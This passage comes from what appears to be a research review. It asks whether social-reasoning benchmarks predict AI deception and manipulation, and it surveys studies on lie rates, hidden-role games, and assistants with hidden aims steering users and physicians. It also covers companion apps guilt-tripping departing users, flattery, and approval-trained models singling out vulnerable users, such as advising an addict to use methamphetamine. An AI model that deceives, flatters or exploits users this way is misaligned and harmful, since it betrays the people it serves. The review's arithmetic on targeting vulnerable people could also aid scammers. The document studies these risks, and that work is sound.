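The last column of the table shows what happens if a wrong guess loses 4 points instead, perhaps because it offends people or makes them suspicious.

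| Guesser | Accuracy | Average gain, wrong guess costs 2 | Average gain, wrong guess costs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 53% | 0.12 | −0.82 |
| Best frontier model | 57% | 0.28 | −0.58 |
| Fine-tuned model | 74% | 0.96 | 0.44 |
| Perfect guesser | 100% | 2.00 | 2.00 |

If a wrong guess about the target loses as much as a correct one gains, tailoring helps on average once the model is right more than half the time, but at 57% accuracy it achieves only a seventh of the possible gain. If a wrong guess loses twice as much as a correct one gains, the model has to be right more than two-thirds of the time for tailoring to help on average.

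A model can do better if it can predict when it is likely to be right. Suppose the 57% model is 90% accurate on a tenth of people and can identify them. If it tailors its message only for them, and loses 4 points for each mistake, it gains 0.14 points on average instead of losing 0.58. Few social benchmarks measure this ability, since they give a lucky guess the same credit as a confident correct answer.

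The real figures from Hackenburg and Margetts are less favourable to tailoring than the invented ones. Tailored messages did 1.4 points worse than untargeted ones when based on correct data and 3.1 points worse when based on wrong data. If these averages are taken at face value, improving guessing accuracy from 57% to 74% would recover about 0.3 points, and even a perfect guesser would do better by sending everyone the same message.

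### When a few people matter most

These results are all averages, so they don't show whether a correct guess makes a very large difference for a few people. The 0.43-point effect in the Levers study could mean that personal data helped a little with everyone, or that it did nothing for 98% of people and moved the other 2% by more than 20 points. Gausen stresses that users differ in how susceptible they are, which matters because a scammer needs only the susceptible ones.

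Experimenters have barely looked for such people. Hackenburg and Margetts compared groups by gender, education, party, political engagement, religion and age. The only difference they found was that people aged 46 or older were more persuaded by the tailored messages than younger people were. With six comparisons, the chance of at least one such result by luck is roughly one in four. The weaknesses that matter to a manipulator, such as a recent bereavement or a gambling debt, also occur in all these groups, and a message about NATO doesn't exploit them. Researchers could check existing data for an excess of very large opinion changes among people who got personalised messages, but the results would apply only to politics.

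Even moderately accurate guesses could help someone find rare targets. If 20 of 1,000 pensioners were recently widowed and would trust a caller offering help with a late spouse's pension, a scammer calling at random would reach one of them in every 50 calls. A model that is 74% accurate on both the widowed and the others would flag about 15 of the 20 and 255 others, so one in 18 calls to the people it flags would reach a target. At 57% accuracy, it would be one in 38. The wasted calls cost almost nothing if a language model makes them, but each one gives somebody a chance to warn the bank.

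This makes the objection serious for anyone who dismisses personalised manipulation because its average effects are small, but the objection gives less support to social benchmarks. A scammer looking for recently widowed people can read death notices, which are far more reliable than a model's guess, and then needs only a believable script. Inference is more valuable when no such record exists and a vulnerability shows only in how someone talks, as with loneliness or growing confusion. To test whether a benchmark tracks that ability, researchers could have models read conversations with consenting volunteers and check whether models with higher benchmark scores are better at identifying the volunteers who separately reported feeling lonely.

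## Deception evaluations

A scammer gains little from spotting a lonely or confused person if they can't then make that person believe something false. Deception also seems to be where theory of mind is most clearly necessary, because the classic theory-of-mind tests are about false beliefs.

### Misleading with and without a theory of mind

*Understanding Large Language Models* recounts a 1983 argument by the psychologist Heinz Wimmer and colleagues that deception requires a concept of false belief, because the deceiver has to treat the other person's mistake as a step towards a goal. Suppose a householder tells a burglar that a diamond is in the kitchen when it is in the study. To plan this lie, she has to see that he will believe her, that his belief will be wrong, and that he will act on it. The argument fits the finding that honest three-year-olds began to lie after theory of mind training.

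But people and animals can also mislead others without such a plan. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025) gives the example of the anglerfish, which waggles a lure and needs no idea of what its prey believes. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a hypothetical program that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it will make the trade and hide it, though nothing in the program refers to anyone's beliefs.

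A language model can mislead by repeating a pattern. When asked for a used-car advertisement, it may write "one careful owner" because such advertisements often say that. It can also mislead by following instructions, as when a shop's chatbot tells every customer that an offer ends tonight. In that case, the person who wrote the instructions, not the model, thought about what customers would believe.

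One way to test for deception is to vary whether the lie could work. Shkolnikov had two open models play a trading agent whose manager asks whether it had inside information. The preference for hiding the truth was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma 4, and 13 points higher for Qwen 3.6, when the manager didn't already know than when the manager did. But the effect depended on how the question was worded. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen with positive wording, and only 8 and 1 with negative wording. The models may also have answered this way because they learned from ordinary writing that people confess to those who already know.

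In another experiment, Shkolnikov gave the models a goal and a reason to hide the tip, and in some cases also a tactic, which was to describe the trade as the result of public analysis. Adding the tactic raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. A scammer can supply a tactic just as easily, so a model with little insight into people could still be useful in a scam.

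### Hagendorff's burglar stories

*Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, 2023) tested ten models on stories much like the one about the diamond. In the simple deception task, the model plays someone who knows where an expensive object is and wants to keep it from a burglar, and it chooses which of two rooms to point out to him. In the harder task, the burglar knows that the model's character plans to trick him, so the model has to name the right room to mislead him. A second set of stories uses labels on boxes instead of rooms. Matching false-belief questions ask only where somebody will look.

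| Task | ChatGPT, rooms | ChatGPT, labels | GPT-4, rooms | GPT-4, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say where a misled person will look | 99% | 83% | 99% | 98% |
| Say where a person warned of the trick will look | 86% | 94% | 95% | 99% |
| Mislead a burglar | 90% | 98% | 98% | 100% |
| Mislead a burglar who expects a trick | 6% | 3% | 12% | 62% |

Both models correctly predicted that a person who had been warned would look in the other place, but they mostly failed to use this to mislead a burglar who had been warned. ChatGPT seems to have treated the harder task as the simple one and kept pointing to the wrong room, as one would expect from a learned pattern such as "send burglars the wrong way". When Hagendorff asked GPT-4 to think step by step about everyone's intentions and beliefs, its success rose from 12% to 70% with rooms and from 62% to 73% with labels. As with the reminders on SimpleToM,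 a prompt brought out much of the missing ability.

Hagendorff also found that, across the ten models, scores on the simple false-belief questions correlated with scores on the simple deception tasks at 0.61 for rooms and 0.67 for labels. With so few models, the first correlation could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.9. The two tests also use nearly the same stories, so a model that can follow the story has an advantage on both. And the models ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4, so general capability is an obvious explanation for the correlations.

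Shkolnikov objects that the stories state who knows what and give the model a goal that only a deceptive answer achieves. The model doesn't have to discover anything about the burglar, and its success doesn't show that it would choose to deceive anyone. Hagendorff likewise says that the study can't show how inclined models are to deceive in general.

The finding that models are weak on harder tasks is probably out of date. In the 2026 experiments by Slater and colleagues, GPT-5 succeeded on 80% of the tasks that involved planting false beliefs, some of which were about what other characters believed.

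### Games with hidden roles

In games such as Mafia, Werewolf and Among Us, a few players win by hiding their role while the rest try to identify them. The hidden players also have to guess what the others suspect, so the games seem well suited to comparing social inference with deception. However, most studies report who won and don't measure the two skills separately.

Larger models were better liars in early studies. In a game called Hoodwinked, killers played by GPT-4 avoided being caught more often than killers played by smaller models. Models had more trouble detecting lies. According to *WOLF* (2025), which introduces a version of Werewolf for language models, models in Hoodwinked were poor at spotting liars, and models in another game, The Traitors, lied but were easily deceived themselves. Lying may be easier because a liar already knows the truth and needs only a plausible story,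 while detecting a lie requires working out what someone else is hiding.

In *Lies We Can See*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a version of Among Us in the video game Minecraft, with two imposters among eight players. Models that did well as imposters also tended to do well as crewmates. This doesn't contradict the earlier studies, because most models may be worse at one skill than another even if the same models are best at both.

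Neither win rate cleanly measures a social skill, so together they are weak evidence that inferring intentions and lying well go together. Crewmates can win by finishing their chores without ever suspecting the right person. Imposters have to find and kill people as well as lie, and when the researchers limited them to a first-person view, they killed nobody in ten games. Winning and losing imposters differed most clearly in behaviour that made them look like ordinary crewmates, such as pretending to do a chore. Ahn and colleagues conclude that the underlying model matters more than skill in a particular role, which would also be consistent with general capability explaining both win rates.

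The game Undercover-V offers a better test of whether inferring intentions helps. Five players get the same word, such as "banana", and the spy gets a different one, such as "apple". Nobody knows at first who the spy is. Each player describes their word in a sentence, and then everyone votes to eliminate somebody. In *Inferring Latent Intentions*, Quan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had four models play with and without a step in which they inferred each player's role, including their own. From the improvements they report, the spy won about 10% of games without this step and 14% with it. Adding a program that checked the model's logic raised this to 17%.

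The same models played in each condition, so differences in general capability can't explain the gain. But the extra step also gave them more reasoning to do, which might have helped regardless of what the reasoning was about. The rules also forbid false descriptions, so a spy with "apple" can say "a sweet fruit" but can't claim to have a banana. The result is therefore evidence that inferring intentions helps a model blend in, but it provides little evidence about outright lying.

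In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao (2026) tried to measure the quality of lies by how well an observer could see through them. GPT-4-Turbo read transcripts of 35 Mafia games played by GPT-4o agents and identified the mafia less accurately than it did in games between people. GPT-4o may have been better at hiding its role than people were, or players all run by one model may write so alike that none stands out.

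Human judges don't do much better than chance in a similar task. In *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026), people questioned two AI agents, one of which had permission to lie, and then chose which to shut down. They picked the liar in 56.6% of 415 completed sessions, against 50% for guessing. A simple rule based on how the agents wrote was right 75.6% of the time, because the liar's answers tended to be shorter, vaguer and less helpful. The model's success in fooling people therefore depended partly on what they failed to notice, and a test of the model's social understanding can't measure that.

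### Claude against paid human persuaders

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on deceiving people. In the study, 888 people answered ten two-option questions on trivia, illusions and forecasts. Some worked alone, while others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with a human persuader who earned a bonus for success. The persuader, human or AI, had to argue for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others, chosen at random. Quiz takers knew that their partner could be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

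| Persuader | Arguing for | Correct answers | Compared with working alone (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 70.2% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Right answer | 82.4% | +12.2 |
| People | Right answer | 78.0% | +7.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Wrong answer | 55.1% | −15.1 |
| People | Wrong answer | 62.4% | −7.8 |

Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, so persuasion also affected their pay. If every correct answer paid the same, truthful persuasion would have raised earnings by about 17% with Claude and 11% with human persuaders. Deceptive persuasion would have cut earnings by about 22% with Claude, twice the loss of about 11% with human persuaders. In a second experiment, with partly different questions, DeepSeek v3 lowered accuracy by 17.5 percentage points when it argued for wrong answers.

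Claude doesn't seem to have needed much insight into individual quiz takers. It wrote about 70 words per question, while people wrote 14. Liu and colleagues link its advantage to words that express complete certainty, such as "totally", but they are cautious about this explanation because counting words ignores how the persuader used them. If this explanation is right, Claude was relying on people's general tendency to believe someone who sounds sure.

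On the first question, quiz takers followed Claude about 13 percentage points more often than they followed people, but this lead fell by about a point with each further question. The decline came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. Human persuaders didn't lose influence in this way. People may therefore learn to distrust a model that keeps lying about things they know, but this would do little to protect them from a scammer who needs to deceive them only once.

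### Readiness to lie

Claude misled quiz takers because the researchers had instructed it to, so the experiment measured its ability to deceive. Honesty evaluations instead try to measure how readily a model deceives.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) compares what a model says under pressure with what it says when it has no reason to lie. One item concerns whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The researchers first put the model in a situation where a false answer would be useful, such as a request for a press statement that makes a problem look small. They then ask about the same fact in neutral terms to establish what the model believes. An answer under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts that belief. Honest mistakes and evasive replies don't count.

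The ten models with published lie rates lied in between 27% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63% (Grok 2) of cases. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60).

Later results suggest that training matters a great deal. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives honesty scores of around 45% for most of the models it compares, but 88.3% for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes another MASK-based study that found large differences between model families, even among models of similar size and accuracy. The negative correlation with computing power may therefore reflect how companies trained a particular generation of models, and it could disappear in the next.

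MASK mixes a model's readiness to help its user deceive others with its readiness to deceive that user. Some of its prompts ask the model to write disinformation or to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods (*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, 2025). Whether a model agrees is useful evidence about misuse, but it doesn't show whether the model would deceive its own user unasked.

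Taylor and Bergen's experiment comes closer to testing whether models deceive without being told to. Eighteen models played a game in which the model chose A or B and sent the other player a message about its choice before the other player chose. The instructions didn't mention lying. In the competitive version, the model could gain by misleading the other player. Eleven models misstated their choice significantly more often in this version than in one where nobody could win anything. Eleven also did so more often when the message could still influence the other player's choice than when it came too late.

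Models with better reasoning scores adjusted their lying more to these incentives. The statistically significant correlations were between 0.53 and 0.59, across 17 models. One reasoning test covers judgements about causes, and the other is a logic puzzle about who is telling the truth. Neither is a social commonsense benchmark, so the result doesn't show that understanding people makes models more deceptive. Reasoning versions of two models also misstated their choices more than the ordinary versions did, but the versions may have differed in other parts of their training.

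A model that scores well on honesty in one situation may not be honest in another. gpt-oss-120b, which did very well on MASK, was among the models that misstated their choice more often when doing so could benefit them. It did so less often after the researchers added the sentence "Remember that lying is morally wrong". With that sentence, GPT-4 Turbo stopped lying entirely, but Llama 3 70B still lied at a fairly high rate.

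### Why social scores can't reveal readiness

The right answer to a social commonsense question doesn't depend on what the model would do with the knowledge. If Mary doesn't know that the crisps are mouldy, a model that would warn her and a model that would sell them to her should both answer that she doesn't know. Both would get the same score, however hard or well written the question is.

A single model's readiness to deceive can also change. When Hagendorff removed the burglar from the story, GPT-4 pointed someone to the wrong room in 0.4% of cases. After a prompt that encouraged it to think about rivals and unethical strategies, it did so in 60%. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) raised Llama-3.3-70B's honesty on MASK from 53.6% to as much as 81.2% by adjusting the model's internal activity while it wrote. A social benchmark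 score taken beforehand would not predict either change.

Social scores could still be correlated with dishonesty across models because, as with sycophancy, both may rise with computing power. MASK reports a correlation of −0.60 between computing power and honesty. If a social benchmark had a correlation of 0.85 with computing power, these two correlations alone would produce a correlation of about −0.51 between social scores and honesty.

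Published figures for three models illustrate that social benchmark scores may be a poor guide to honesty. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 all scored between 95% and 98% on SimpleToM's questions about what a character knows. On MASK, they lied in 44.5%, 33.4% and 42.9% of cases, respectively. Three models are too few to establish a correlation, but their scores on those SimpleToM questions gave no reason to expect Claude to lie less than the other two.

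### Social scores and successful deception

How often a model lies is also a poor guide to how well it lies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had one of the lower lie rates on MASK but still misled quiz takers better than people paid to do so, so developers can't assume that a relatively honest model would be harmless if someone got it to lie.

Aoshima and Akiyama (2025), in *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, propose measuring theory of mind in safety evaluations, partly because of reports of deceptive behaviour. They found that open models had improved at reading comprehension without a comparable improvement in theory of mind. Theory of mind tests may therefore measure more than general progress, but the finding doesn't show that their scores predict deception.

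Only two of these studies measured social understanding and success at deception on the same models. Hagendorff's correlations are positive, but they come from ten old models and nearly identical stories. Scores on Slater and colleagues' belief questions identified the weakest models but didn't predict which of the stronger ones would be best at planting false beliefs. Both results are consistent with planned deception requiring a minimum level of social understanding, though neither study tested whether models could deceive real people.

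The quiz could fill that gap if researchers tested many models with both the quiz and a hard social test. The quiz already separates truthful from deceptive persuasion, so researchers could check whether social scores predict success at misleading people after controlling for how persuasive each model is when it tells the truth. This would require many quiz takers. With 354 per model, as Claude had, the difference between two models would be statistically significant only if the accuracy of the people they tried to mislead differed by about five percentage points.

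## Studies of users being exploited

In the experiment that compared Claude with paid human persuaders, the quiz takers whom Claude misled knew that their partner might not be helpful. But someone who asks an assistant which fitness tracker to buy usually assumes that it is trying to help them. That trust gives an assistant much of the access that a scammer has to work for. Several studies have tested what happens when someone abuses that trust.

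### Assistants with a hidden aim

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people discuss hypothetical decisions with GPT-4o. Each person considered three problems, either financial (such as choosing a weight-loss medication) or emotional (such as a fight with a close friend). Every problem had one good option and three harmful ones. In the financial problems, for example, the harmful options were a product with the marks of a scam, one that exceeded the budget, and one that looked cheap but locked the buyer into a subscription. Participants rated the options, talked to the assistant for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

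The neutral version of the assistant tried to help. A second version had a secret target, one of the harmful options. Under its instructions, it would earn 100 points if the user ended up preferring the target, 50 for another harmful option and nothing for the good one. The third version had the same aim plus a list of psychological strategies, such as charm, guilt and false urgency.

| Assistant | Shifted to a harmful option: financial | Shifted to a harmful option: emotional | Shifted to the good option: financial | Shifted to the good option: emotional |
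|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% | 31.7% | 28.2% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 42.3% | 5.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden aim and strategies | 59.6% | 41.5% | 4.4% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives 35.8% instead of 28.3% for the neutral assistant in financial decisions, but only the lower figure fits the overall rate reported in the text. The harmful shifts also include moves from one harmful option to another, so not all of these shifts were away from a good choice.

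Adding strategies to the hidden aim had no detectable extra effect, but with about 38 people in each group, the study could have missed an increase of roughly ten points. The strategies may also have made the assistant's aim easier to notice. In the financial problems, 29% of people who used the version with strategies mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13% of those who used the version with only the aim. Even so, most people called each version helpful.

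The study later appeared in the journal PNAS. According to Nonalgorithmic's commentary *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), the published version reports that a hidden aim raised the odds of preferring an inferior option by about five to eight times.

Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to influence people. This supports the view that disposition matters more than skill, but the experiment can't separate the two. All three versions of the model had the user's scores on a short personality questionnaire. Both manipulative versions also had instructions to reason about the user's beliefs, desires and emotions before replying, and to consider weaknesses associated with the user's personality. Comparing these two versions shows that a list of tactics adds little when the model is already reasoning about the user. To learn how much that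 reasoning contributed, researchers would need a version with the hidden objective but without the personality scores or the instruction to reason about the user.

### Tactics and results

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, from Google DeepMind, compared manipulative tactics with results on a much larger scale, in nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people. One version of the model had a covert goal and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics. Another had the goal but no such instructions, and was told not to deceive anyone. The comparison group read cards that argued for one side, so the experiments measured the model's effect beyond that of the cards.

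In the public policy studies, another language model checked every reply for eight tactics, including appeals to fear and false promises. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the version told to use them and 8.8% of those from the other version. But the two versions did not differ significantly in how well they strengthened opinions, reversed them or got people to agree to sign a petition, and both did better than the cards on all three.

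The tactics may have helped in the other domains. In finance, the version told to use them was better at strengthening views people already leaned towards, but not at reversing views or getting people to invest a bonus. In health, it reversed more views than the other version did. The researchers didn't count tactics in these two domains, so they couldn't check whether the more successful version had used more of them.

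People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned other groups or encouraged distrust of the person's surroundings. A model may use guilt when somebody is already refusing, so the first result doesn't show that guilt backfires. The researchers also compared up to eight tactics with four outcomes without correcting for the number of comparisons, so one or two of these associations could be due to chance.

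How often a model uses manipulative tactics is therefore a poor guide to how much it influences people. Having a goal and a conversation in which to pursue it mattered more than planning recognisable tactics. The model was most effective in finance and least effective in health, and results in India differed from those in the United Kingdom or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Because the model was the same throughout, a single social benchmark score could not have predicted these differences.

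### Experts who follow their assistant

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin), published by Anthropic in October 2026, tested whether people with professional training resist an assistant that pushes them in one direction. Fifty specialists in causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with what causes what, analysed data from a fictional farming cooperative with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They then recommended whether to expand an advisory programme for farms.

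The analysis involved four choices of method with no single right answer. One was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or yield for the money spent (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). For each choice, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and the experts didn't know this. According to the German trade site KIberblick (*Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, 2026), the agent had instructions to stay honest and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

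The experts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. They would have agreed with a coin flip half the time anyway, so the agent didn't cause all of these choices. If nobody picked an option just to defy the agent, a simple calculation gives the share it did cause. Let s be the share of choices that depended on the agent. The remaining choices would match its option half the time, so

s + (1 − s) / 2 = 0.86

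and s is 0.72. In other words, a coin flip settled nearly three-quarters of the decisions about method.

The agent also changed the minds of experts who had already taken a side. They were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent argued against them than if it agreed. Its direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 points, and not statistically significant. But the options it had favoured earlier alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The agent therefore seems to have influenced the final recommendation mostly through earlier technical choices, although the researchers had not planned the prediction analysis in advance.

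When the experts explained their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, but only 15% mentioned the agent. This casts doubt on the usual assumption that experts still make the decisions that matter, which Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes.

Following the agent was not necessarily foolish. A Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), reports that 6% of analyses done with the agent had serious flaws, compared with 55% of those done without it. Nobody was exploited either, because every option the agent favoured was defensible. The study measures the influence that comes with a trusted position. That influence came from access and delivery, since the agent was there at the moment of choice with a ready argument. The agent may have used what it learned about the expert to argue better, but inference can't have determined which option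 it pushed, because a coin flip decided that.

Physicians made clearly bad choices when an AI assistant steered them that way. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) gave 225 physicians anonymised cases from their own specialty, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and similar conditions. Each physician used the same model twice without knowing its instructions. The model steered them towards the correct options in one condition and towards options that an expert panel had judged harmful in the other.

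Physicians made harmful decisions 2% of the time with the honest assistant and 49% of the time with the hostile one. Correct decisions fell from 83% to 25%. Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision with the hostile assistant, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. Only two physicians said they suspected systematic steering. More clinical experience gave no clear protection.

Both conditions used the same model, so the 47-point difference came from its instructions. This is strong evidence that the model's aim matters. Ability may matter too, since a model that knew less medicine or wrote less convincingly might have failed to mislead anyone. Medical knowledge probably helped more here than insight into the doctors' feelings.

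Trust doesn't always turn into influence, however. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants decided how much to donate after discussing it with a chatbot, with another person, or with nobody. They rated the chatbot as more convincing, more trustworthy and more sycophantic than the human adviser, but donations did not differ across the three groups. The effects may have cancelled out if some advisers encouraged giving and others discouraged it. Still, people's ratings of an assistant are a poor substitute for measuring their behavior.

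Warnings may not help people much. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence*, reports that telling users an AI is biased doesn't make them any better at avoiding its effects.

### Growing attached over a month

All these experiments were short, whereas people may talk to a companion app every day for months. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2025) followed about 2,000 UK adults for four weeks. The researchers adjusted a model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", which roughly means behaving like a friend who wants to stay close.

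People enjoyed the relationship-seeking models less over the weeks, but they showed more signs of attachment and a stronger wish for future AI companionship. Gausen describes this pattern as addiction-like. A month of conversations did not detectably improve people's psychological or social wellbeing.

The researchers produced the attachment by making the models more relationship-seeking in general, so much of the effect came from disposition and repeated access. Delivery also mattered, because moderately relationship-seeking models created stronger attachment than extreme ones. A very eager companion may seem false or tiring. A model that could tell how much warmth each person wants might create even stronger attachment, but the trial did not test this.

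A company can exploit users' attachment by charging for it or using it to keep them talking, though attachment isn't exploitation in itself. A product team that asked users each week how much they enjoyed the conversations would also miss the problem, because enjoyment was falling while attachment grew.

### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Some companion apps already use people's attachment to keep them from leaving. Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025) had a language model play users of six popular apps, including Replika and Character.AI, and say goodbye 1,200 times. About 37% of the apps' replies were emotionally manipulative. In some of these, the companion complained that the user was leaving too soon. In others, it suggested that it would suffer alone or hinted at something the user would miss.

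The researchers then tested such replies on about 3,300 American adults in controlled chats. Compared with a plain farewell, the most effective replies increased engagement after the goodbye, such as sending more messages, by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or to answer back in annoyance, not out of enjoyment.

These replies need almost no insight into the individual. The app only has to recognise a goodbye, and it can then say much the same thing to everybody. It has access to the user because the user opened it, and saying goodbye is a social ritual in which leaving without a reply feels rude. One of the six apps, a wellbeing app called Flourish, showed no such manipulation. All six can recognise a goodbye, so the difference in how they respond points to the choices of the companies that build them.

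However, manipulative farewells also made people more likely to say that they would stop using the app. A company could lose fewer users if it knew which ones would feel guilty and stay, and which would feel insulted and leave. Companies that use the same trick on everyone may therefore have a reason to develop products that are better at reading users.

### Flattery and training on approval

Flattery also works without much insight. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that eleven models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, including when the user described deceiving or harming somebody. In experiments with 1,604 people, those who discussed a conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher and were more willing to use it again.

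A model that agrees with everyone doesn't need to work out who wants agreement. Its effect on users comes mostly from a general tendency to agree, which training can produce without anyone intending it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. The company said one cause may have been a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened other signals that had kept flattery in check.

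Anthropic and outside researchers searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it had undermined people's judgement. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats* reports distorted beliefs about reality in about one conversation in 1,300 and distorted actions in one in 6,000. Anthropic stresses that Claude's influence is helpful in the vast majority of cases. But according to The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"*, the affected users at first rated these conversations positively, so training models to earn good ratings would reward some of the most damaging conversations.

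These records don't show that Claude set out to exploit anybody. When a user asks a model to confirm a delusion and it does, the user supplies both the false belief and the wish to have it confirmed. The model only has to agree, which it can do without planning to exploit the user.

### Picking out the vulnerable user

The clearest case in which inference was essential comes from Marcus Williams and colleagues (2024), who trained language models to win approval from simulated users in settings such as therapy and travel booking. The models learned to manipulate users without being told to. In one conversation, a trained model advised a recovering addict to take a small dose of methamphetamine to get through the working week.

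When only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to this sort of treatment, the models learned to identify them and behaved well with the rest. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to reveal the problem.

Simple arithmetic shows why the models had to tell users apart. Let v be the share of users who are vulnerable, h the share of them that a model correctly singles out, and f the share of other users it singles out by mistake. Suppose that manipulating a vulnerable user gains g points of approval, and trying it on anyone else loses l points. Manipulation then raises average approval only if

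v × h × g > (1 − v) × f × l

If 2% of users are vulnerable and gains and losses are equal, the share of vulnerable users a model spots (h) must be more than 49 times the share of other users it misjudges (f). A model that spots 90% of the vulnerable users must therefore misjudge fewer than 2% of the others. The fine-tuned model that guessed hidden facts with 74% accuracy would fall far short of this if it were equally accurate for both groups.

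By the same formula, inference hardly matters when a failed attempt loses the manipulator nothing or when most people are susceptible. For a scam email, l is zero, so any success is a gain. In Sabour and colleagues' financial problems, about 60% of decisions shifted to a harmful option, so a dishonest seller would have had little reason to single anyone out. Social insight becomes valuable when few people are vulnerable and failed attempts hurt the manipulator, for example because the others complain or leave.

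The models in Williams's experiments were not exceptionally perceptive by current standards, and the main one had only eight billion parameters. Its ordinary language skills were enough to recognise a gullible user, and training on approval rewarded it for using that ability. Simulated users may show their weaknesses more plainly than real people, so picking out a gullible 2% of real users could take much more skill.

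More recently, *Et Tu, Brute?* (Mireshghallah, 2026) tested 13 commercial models that had not been trained to exploit users. Each acted as a personal agent that could read a user's emails and profile before choosing flights, health insurance or graduate programmes. Eight of the models systematically chose more expensive options for wealthier users, even when the requests were identical.

Good service could explain part of this, since some wealthy people would rather pay for a better flight, but it can't explain why some agents acted on the wealth they had inferred even when the user asked for the cheapest option. Agents could also infer wealth from emails unrelated to the task. Blocking financial information removed most of the difference, which shows that the inference caused most of it. Blocking other personal details didn't help, and for insurance it could increase the difference by up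 to 40%, as the agents relied on the remaining clues. More capable models did no better, and Claude Opus 4.8 showed the largest effect.

The agents didn't need to persuade users, who had already handed over the decision. Access and inference were enough to cost users money. The experiments don't establish that any model was trying to exploit them. The models may have learned to associate rich people with expensive purchases, though users lose the same amount of money either way.

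### Aims, design and insight

In most of these cases, an aim or a product decision explains the harm better than social insight does. The same model helped or misled doctors depending on its instructions, and an app can keep users by showing them a complaint whenever they leave. But Sabour and colleagues, Google DeepMind, and Barrit and colleagues all varied a model's aims or tactics without varying how well it understood people, so their experiments can't show that social insight matters less.

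The people most at risk are also missing from the experiments. Sabour and colleagues excluded anyone with a reported physical or mental illness, for good ethical reasons. Among the remaining participants, lower self-esteem was associated with more harmful financial shifts, though this was one of many traits they tested. If insight matters mainly for finding and exploiting a few fragile people, studies that screen them out will underestimate its importance.

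When exploiting users required insight, it was mostly a kind that social commonsense benchmarks don't measure. SocialIQA uses a majority answer key, so it rewards knowledge of typical reactions. But an exploiter that has to be selective needs to notice the person who would react differently, such as the one user in fifty who will take dangerous advice and be grateful for it. A model could agree with the majority on every question and still miss that person, and a small model trained on approval could learn to find them without its benchmark score rising.
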